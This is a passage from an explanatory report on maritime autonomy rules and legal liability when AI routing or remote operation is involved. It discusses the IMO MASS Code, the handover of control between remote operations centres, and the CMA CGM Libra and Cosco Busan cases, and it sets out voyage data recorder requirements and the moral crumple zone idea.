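The second version is the most awkward. Its supplier could call the turn a recommendation because the officer is free to refuse it. But if the officer is busy on the radio for 20 seconds, the ship turns without the officer having accepted anything. A company that buys such a system should ask the flag state about the Code before putting the system into use.

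Some useful provisions of the Code do not cover masters who receive only ordinary advice. Under the Code, software should be transparent and explainable, and operators should be able to check its output at any time. A company could include the same requirements in its contract with a routing service. It could also adopt the rule on voyage plans, so that an update from shore does not reach the steering system until the master approves it.

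### Handing over command

The Code separates responsibility for the ship from control of it. A remote operator may steer from shore while the master is on board and remains responsible. If they disagree, the master has the final say. But only one location should have control at a time, so the master may have to take control back from the remote operations centre (ROC) before the ship responds to the bridge.

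When control moves between the ship and a remote operations centre (ROC), or between two ROCs, the necessary information should move with it, and the ship should never be without control. Both the ship and the ROC should clearly show where control lies. When command moves to an ROC or between ROCs, the new master needs enough time to understand the situation and should know the ship and the centre before taking responsibility.

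Suppose the bulk carrier in the port approach had no crew, and control was passing from one ROC to another when the ferry appeared. The incoming master can already see the ferry on a screen but has not accepted command. The outgoing master is still responsible and would do best to postpone the handover and deal with the ferry. The worst outcome would be for each master to assume the other was acting.

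The display the Code calls for might not prevent this, because it shows which location has control, not which master has command. To make that clear, the incoming master could say "I have command", the outgoing master could repeat it, and both centres could record the time.

### Disputes the rules leave open

On a conventional ship, no general rule ranks one piece of advice above another. Advice from a vessel traffic service (VTS) does not outrank a pilot's, and a program's recommendation does not gain authority because a shore office has forwarded it. The master has to judge each on its merits, but may not have time to do so if nobody can explain where a recommendation came from.

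The master of a remotely operated ship remains responsible while asleep. The MASS Code requires the master to approve changes to the voyage plan, but does not specify whether a deputy may do so during those hours. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) records the committee's decision that separate provisions on delegating the master's tasks were unnecessary "at this stage". The committee also noted the view that the roles of the master and the remote operations centre need careful assessment.

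Each ship can have only one responsible master at a time, but the Code's manning chapter does not limit how many ships a master may be responsible for. It allows one ROC to operate several ships under a watchkeeping plan that the flag states concerned have approved. If two of those ships met dangerous traffic at the same time, a master responsible for both would have to neglect one. A flag state could prevent this by approving only one ship per master.

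The ROC may also belong to a different company from the one that operates the ship. The Code then allows the centre to have its own safety management system, which should supplement the ship's. That wording suggests the ship's procedures come first. But a remote operator who receives conflicting instructions from their employer and the master needs a clearer answer, so the two companies should put one in writing before the ship sails.

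Under the Code, the master should be on board whenever there are "crew or persons on board". Read literally, this would require an uncrewed ship that took on a pilot to take on a master too, which the drafters may not have intended. Yet under the chapter on search and rescue, people rescued by a ship should be able to communicate with a remote operations centre (ROC), which seems to allow for people on board without a master. The Code also does not specify who should carry out a pilot's helm orders when there is no helmsman.

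Two systems on the same ship may also disagree. Under the Code, a stability system should be able to suggest changes of course and speed when waves make the ship move too violently, but a collision-avoidance system might recommend the opposite turn. The Code calls for the navigation system to work with other systems to prevent conflicting commands, but does not specify whether avoiding the other ship or the waves should take priority. The right priority will depend on which danger is more immediate, so a fixed ranking could be worse than none. The master at least needs to see that the systems disagree, rather than only a single recommended course.

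### When binding rules might arrive

Under the timetable in IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), governments are to adopt a mandatory code by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. Until then, governments can try out the voluntary version and report what they learn. The working group did not have time in May to design this trial period, so the committee passed the task to its next session, in December 2026. The outcome of that session is not yet known.

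The dates for the mandatory code may well slip. IMO records that several delegations called them unrealistic and suggested 2036 rather than 2032 for entry into force. The working group accepted that 2032 was ambitious but kept 2030 as the target for adoption. DNV points out that governments may also adopt the code before the trial period ends. If governments want evidence on how masters, pilots and ROCs resolve disagreements, they will need to ask for it early. A report form that covers only accidents and equipment failures would miss a case in which a master overrode the system in time and nothing happened.

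## Who is held responsible after an accident?

Under the MASS Code, each ship has one responsible master, but others may also have to answer for an accident. After a serious casualty, investigators, courts and licensing bodies may all examine the same few minutes on the bridge. They ask different questions, so they can blame different people without contradicting each other.

### Four kinds of proceeding

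A safety investigation looks for causes to help prevent similar accidents. The NTSB's *Allision of Hong Kong-Registered Containership M/V Cosco Busan with the Delta Tower* (2009) notes that US law bars the agency's reports from civil actions for damages. Claimants have to prove the facts again with their own witnesses and experts.

A civil court decides who pays. In England, the claimant must show that its case is more likely than not to be true, while a criminal court must be sure that the defendant committed an offence. Professional discipline is separate and concerns the seafarer's licence. The Dutch court that suspended the licence of the *Eemslift Hendrika*'s master was judging only his conduct as a seafarer.

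### The case against each party

The table gives one main rule for each party in a named jurisdiction, and other countries' rules differ. The "tonnage cap" comes from the 1976 Convention on Limitation of Liability for Maritime Claims, which has the force of law in the UK. The cap limits total damages for most claims after an accident to a sum based on the ship's size. A party loses the cap only if it personally intended the loss, or acted recklessly and knew such a loss would probably result.

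| Party | What the other side must prove | Limit or immunity |
|---|---|---|
| Master | UK criminal law: a deliberate act or a neglect of duty that endangered the ship, other property or people | None in criminal law; the tonnage cap applies to civil claims |
| Company | England, cargo claims: the ship was unseaworthy and this caused the loss | No liability if the company proves due diligence; otherwise the tonnage cap |
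| Charterer | England, owner's claim: the charterer's commercial order caused the loss | Tonnage cap, but not for damage to the hired ship itself |
| Pilot | UK: negligence | £1,000 plus the pilotage charge for the voyage |
| VTS authority | US, for a service run by the Coast Guard: negligence | Most federal appeals courts protect the government's policy choices |
| Software supplier | England: breach of contract, or negligence that caused injury or physical damage | Whatever cap the contract contains; the 1976 convention does not list suppliers |

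A master has a defence to the UK offence in section 58 of the Merchant Shipping Act 1995 if he could have avoided committing it only by disobeying a lawful command. A recommendation is not a command, so a master who followed a recommendation would need another defence, such as that he could not reasonably have foreseen the harm. Under section 100, an owner commits an offence by failing to take all reasonable steps to have the ship operated safely.

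The difference between an order and a recommendation also matters to charterers. Under English law, the charterer must indemnify the owner for losses caused by obeying its commercial orders, and since the *Hill Harmony* these can include an order to take a particular ocean route. If the charterer only recommends the route and the master accepts it, the owner will find it harder to recover the loss.

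Victims can still be compensated despite the pilot's low liability limit. Under the UK's Pilotage Act 1987, the shipowner remains liable for the ship's navigation even where the law requires a pilot. In the US, a decision about when to close a port in fog may count as a protected policy choice, but a wrong message to a particular ship probably would not.

### The *CMA CGM Libra*

The leading English case on defective voyage plans, *Alize v Allianz*, concerns the *CMA CGM Libra*, a container ship that left Xiamen, China, at 01:33 on 18 May 2011. The second officer had prepared the plan, and no AI was involved. According to the Court of Appeal's judgment (Flaux, 2020), the planned course kept the ship inside the buoyed channel all the way. The master left the channel for water that his chart showed to be more than 30 metres deep, and by 02:35 he had concluded that the ship was aground.

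Five months earlier, an official notice had warned that many depths in and near Xiamen were less than charted. A note on the working chart referred to that notice, but neither the chart nor the plan spelled out the danger. The trial judge held that the chart needed a plain warning, such as "depths less than charted exist outside the fairway". He found that the master was negligent to leave the channel but would probably have stayed in it if the warning had been there.

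The ship's owners wanted the cargo owners to share the cost of the emergency. Under a maritime rule called general average, ship and cargo owners share the extraordinary costs of saving a voyage, but cargo owners need not pay if the shipowner's legal fault caused the danger. The dispute therefore depended on the Hague Rules. These international rules on carrying goods by sea require the carrier to exercise due diligence to make the ship seaworthy before and at the start of the voyage, but excuse it from liability for the crew's errors in navigation, an exception lawyers call nautical fault.

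The owners argued that planning a passage is part of navigation, so the exception protected them. The UK Supreme Court's *Alize 1954 and another v Allianz Elementar Versicherungs AG and others* (2021) summarises why all five judges rejected this argument. An error in navigation can also make a ship unseaworthy, and the exception does not excuse a carrier whose lack of due diligence made the ship unseaworthy and so caused the loss. A ship is usually considered unseaworthy if a prudent owner who knew of the defect would have had it fixed before sailing. A ship that sails with a passage plan defective enough to endanger it will probably fail this test.

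The owners also argued that they had done their part by providing a competent crew and proper equipment. The Court held that the carrier must answer for a lack of care by anyone working to make the ship seaworthy, including the master and deck officers. This applies even to planning, which is the master's responsibility and needs a seafarer's skill.

A flaw in a plan does not always make the owner liable. Dow and Cooper (2026), in *Shipping*, describe the *Happy Aras*, a 2026 English Admiralty Court case involving a plan that failed to mark "no go" areas. The court did not find that this made the ship unseaworthy, and the plan's defects had not caused the grounding.

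### If software had made the plan

The prudent-owner test depends on the state of the plan, regardless of who made it. The CML CMI Database, a collection of maritime judgments, reports that the Supreme Court compared the officers' planning with work by specialist ship repairers, for which the carrier is also responsible. The Court contrasted this with a mistake a shipbuilder made before the carrier acquired the ship, though the carrier may still be liable if reasonable care would have revealed the defect later.

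Those comparisons suggest how English courts might treat faulty software under the Hague Rules. The results below are inferred from a judgment about human planners.

| What went wrong | Probable result for the owner |
|---|---|
| A program omits a published warning and no officer notices before sailing | Liable, because a careful check would have found it |
| A routing company's software makes a faulty plan for this voyage | Liable if the company was careless, as with a specialist repairer |
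| The program had a hidden fault before the owner bought it, and no reasonable test would have revealed it | The owner's best defence |
| A faulty route update arrives after sailing and the master follows it | Possibly excused as nautical fault, if the owner had proper systems for checking updates |

The last row means that the same bad route could cost the owner a great deal if it arrived an hour before departure, but little if it arrived an hour after. The owner therefore has a financial reason to describe an accident as the master's mistake at sea rather than a failure of the planning system. Claimants will argue the opposite and may need the supplier's records to prove it.

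### Claims against the supplier

An owner who has paid for a faulty plan may try to recover the money from the software supplier, usually under their contract. The new EU Product Liability Directive will do little to help the owner. It covers software, including AI, that suppliers place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but does not have to prove negligence. A court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

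The directive excludes damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes, which rules out claims for a merchant ship's hull and nearly all commercial cargo. An injured deckhand or a ferry passenger who lost a private car could still claim. Software already on board may also come under the new rules if the supplier substantially modifies it, and changes from an AI system's continued learning can count as such a modification.

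The EU AI Act regulates how suppliers build and sell AI rather than who pays after an accident. As adopted in 2024, the Act does not directly apply its main duties for high-risk systems, such as logging and human oversight, to AI that is a safety component of equipment under the EU's marine equipment directive. Instead, the European Commission must take those requirements into account when it sets technical standards for such equipment. A weather route sent by email is probably not marine equipment, and the Act's separate list of high-risk uses includes managing road traffic but not advising ships.

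### The *Cosco Busan*

On the morning of 7 November 2007, the container ship *Cosco Busan* left Oakland, California, in thick fog and hit a tower of the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge. Nobody was hurt, but about 53,500 gallons of fuel oil spilled into the bay and killed more than 2,500 birds. The clean-up cost more than $70 million. The bridge team used radar, an electronic chart and radio, but no AI.

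According to Jones's NTSB presentation, *Actions of the Pilot and the Master*, the pilot had 26 years in the job and had made thousands of trips under the bridge. The master had commanded ships for ten years but had joined the company and the ship two weeks before the accident, and had never been to San Francisco.

The master and third officer signed a checklist stating that the pilot and master had discussed and agreed on the passage, but the voyage data recorder, which stores bridge sound and ship data, contained no such discussion. Visibility was so poor that the crew could not always see the bow from the bridge, and one crew member remarked that American ships would not sail in such conditions. The master did not question the departure. He told investigators that he had expected the authorities to close the port if it was unsafe, so he took the open port as official approval. He also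 said the pilot's "cold face" had discouraged him from asking about the plan.

About three minutes before the impact, the VTS operator saw that the ship was too far south and told the pilot that its heading was 235°. That was its course over the ground, the direction in which it was moving. Its heading was about 262°, and the pilot replied that he was steering 280°. The operator asked whether he still meant to use the span between the Delta and Echo towers, but did not mention that the ship was more than 1,000 feet off its expected track. The pilot pointed to the electronic chart and asked the master whether a spot on it was the centre of the bridge. The master said "yeah, yeah", and the ship continued towards the tower at more than 10 knots.

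The NTSB divided the blame like this:

| Party | Main criticism | Place in the findings |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Prescription medicines had impaired his thinking; he communicated poorly with the master | Probable cause |
| Master | He communicated poorly with the pilot and did not oversee him effectively | Probable cause |
| Fleet Management, the operating company | It had not trained the new crew adequately or made sure they followed its procedures | Contributing factor |
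| US Coast Guard, as medical supervisor | It had let the pilot keep working despite what he reported about his health | Contributing factor |
| VTS, run by the Coast Guard | It gave the pilot a wrong heading and no clear warning | Criticised, but not named as a cause |

The NTSB did not name the VTS as a cause because it could not tell whether a clear warning would have prevented the accident. With so little time left, the pilot might have reacted to a warning in a way that made things worse. The stronger criticism is that, in the hours before the accident, the VTS had the power to keep the ship at its berth until the fog lifted, but its operators had no clear guidance on when to use it. A few months after the accident, San Francisco introduced a rule under which the VTS keeps large ships out of critical areas when visibility is below half a nautical mile.

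Other proceedings placed more blame on individuals. Seatrade Maritime's *Coast Guard points finger at Cosco Busan pilot* reports that a separate Coast Guard investigation blamed the pilot for unsafe speed and the master for failing to monitor him. gCaptain's *Pilot Commission Finds Cosco Busan Pilot John Cota At Fault* (2008) reports that the attorney for the state commission that regulates pilots called the accident "unequivocally pilot error". MarineLink's *COSCO BUSAN Pilot Actions* describes a report that found misconduct by the pilot, who had already surrendered his licence. The criminal investigation had made some possible witnesses unavailable for that report, so one proceeding can weaken another.

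In US federal court, the pilot pleaded guilty to environmental offences and was sentenced to ten months in prison. He also lost his profession. Fleet Management pleaded guilty to offences including obstruction of justice, over passage plans that were falsified after the accident, and agreed to pay $10 million. In 2011, Fleet Management and the shipowner agreed to pay $44.4 million to settle government claims. The companies and their insurers paid most of the money.

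### Following bad advice and refusing good advice

Suppose one master follows a program's recommended route into a storm that the program underestimated, and another rejects a recommended turn and collides with a ship that the turn would have avoided. Both made a mistake, but the record of the program's recommendation affects them differently.

The first master can argue that a reasonable person would have trusted what the screen showed. That is only a partial defence, because he still had a duty to check the route, but it shifts attention towards the company and the supplier. The second master's recording shows that he could see the right answer in time to act on it. A claimant can use it as evidence that he should have foreseen the danger.

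Hindsight makes an officer's refusal to follow an AI recommendation look worse than it was. Suppose an officer rejects 50 recommended turns in a year. The officer is right in 45 cases, which nobody investigates, and wrong in five, one of which ends in a collision. The accident file contains only that one refusal, although the officer was right 90% of the time. A fair investigator would also ask for records of the other 49 refusals.

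The legal tests use hindsight to different degrees. The prudent-owner test for seaworthiness uses it by assuming that the owner knew of the defect. Due diligence and negligence depend on what a careful person could have known at the time. English courts also make allowances for a master who chooses wrongly in a sudden emergency created by another ship.

If masters expect more blame for refusing good advice than for following bad advice, that expectation can change what they do. Suppose a master thinks a refusal that proves wrong would hurt his career four times as much as obedience that proves wrong, and p is the chance that the advice is bad. To protect himself, he follows it whenever:

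p × 1 < (1 − p) × 4

This holds for any p below 0.8, so he would follow advice he thought was 75% likely to be wrong. Few masters would reason so coldly with lives at stake, but the same pressure could easily decide a close call. A master can protect himself simply by giving his reason for a refusal aloud, for example "not turning, shallow water to starboard", because the VDR will record it.

### What the recorders keep

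Under the IMO's 2012 performance standard, a voyage data recorder (VDR) stores the ship's position, speed and heading, rudder and engine orders, bridge sound, VHF radio, and images of the radar and electronic chart. Its protected capsules keep at least 48 hours of data, and its long-term storage keeps 30 days. If a recommended turn appears on the electronic chart, the recorder should capture it. A route shown on a separate laptop or a pilot's tablet may not be recorded unless somebody mentions it aloud.

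The MASS Code goes further for the ships it covers. Under paragraph 9.10 of part II, as IMO adopted it, systems should keep electronic data for at least 30 days in enough detail to restore "a complete record" of operations, including remote operations and automated decision-making where applicable. Flag states and accident investigators should receive the data on request, and the SOLAS requirements for VDRs also apply. The Code also calls for software that investigators can audit and trace to the organisations that developed, deployed or operated it.

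The paragraph does not list what a complete record must contain. Four of the required items are especially important when software has advised the master, and a conventional ship outside the Code may not be required to keep the first three.

| Item | Why investigators need it | Who probably holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Retraining can change the advice, so a later version may not reproduce it | Supplier |
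| Inputs, such as the forecast and radar tracks | They show whether the data or the calculation was wrong | Supplier, ship or both |
| Rejected options and their scores | They show how close the program came to recommending something safer | Supplier, if anyone stored them |
| Messages from shore | They show whether somebody pressed the master to accept the advice | Company or charterer |

A VDR would record a call from the office on the bridge loudspeaker but not an email that the master read in his cabin. Thirty days may also be too short, since a surveyor may not discover storm damage to a hull until the next dry-docking, months later. IMO guidance treats the VDR and its data as the shipowner's property, so a master who needs the data to defend himself may have to ask the company that is blaming him. Companies could solve much of this by contractually requiring suppliers to preserve all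 four items after an incident and give the master a copy.

### Cause, liability and blame

"Responsible" has several meanings, so even a perfect record would not settle who is responsible. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four: causing an event, having a task or duty, being legally liable, and being morally responsible. It illustrates them with a fictitious fatal collision between a crewless AI-enabled ship and a crewed vessel.

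Suppose that in that collision the AI mistook the crewed vessel's lights for lights on shore, that the supplier had seen the same error in tests and sold the system anyway, and that a remote master had 20 seconds to intervene and failed.

Porter and colleagues suggest counting something as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient for the result. The AI's mistake is a cause under this test. The supplier's decision to sell and the master's failure to intervene can be causes too, because the test does not single out one main cause. Legal liability might fall on the shipowner, even if nobody in its office did anything wrong. The strongest moral blame belongs to the people at the supplier who knew about the error. Porter and colleagues assume that the AI itself can be neither legally nor morally responsible, since no legal system treats it as a person and it cannot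 choose to act differently.

They also propose that a fair duty should be clear, suited to the situation, achievable with the support available and free of conflict with the person's other duties. The remote master's duty to step in within 20 seconds was clear but probably not achievable. His failure to do so was a cause of the deaths, but it would be wrong to blame him heavily.

### The moral crumple zone

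The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases like the remote master's. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human may absorb the blame despite having had little control over what happened, which protects the technology and its makers.

Many people in shipping defend the principle that accountability "must rest with the person who had the power to override the machine". *AI, Automation and the Human Premium*, an article about AI and crewing from the Company of Master Mariners of Australia, quotes this argument from Steven Jones, founder of the Seafarers Happiness Index. The principle usefully prevents everyone from blaming the software, but it is fair only if the person had the time and information to use that power.

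None of these accidents involved AI, so they can show only whether blame at sea tends to fall on people with little control. In civil law, the *CMA CGM Libra* case is evidence against that. The master was negligent, but the Supreme Court made the owner bear the loss, partly because an owner cannot pass its duty to the crew. The *Cosco Busan*'s pilot does not fit Elish's description either. He had more control than anyone else on the bridge, and he had hidden several of his medicines from the doctor who certified him.

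The *Cosco Busan*'s master is a closer match. He deferred to a pilot who knew the bay far better, and his company had not prepared him or his crew. But he did not use all the control he had. He had more than an hour before departure to ask about the fog and the route, and he could have refused to sail. The master in Kapoor's story of the overripe bananas fits better still, because he had almost no control over the loss he had to explain.

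Criminal and disciplinary proceedings seem more likely than civil ones to create a moral crumple zone. A civil claimant usually pursues the company, which has insurance. A disciplinary court can suspend only a person's licence, so it focuses on the individual even when a shore office or a program influenced the decision. If that court sees the master's refusal but not the 45 correct refusals, the model version or the messages from shore, it may overestimate how much control he had.
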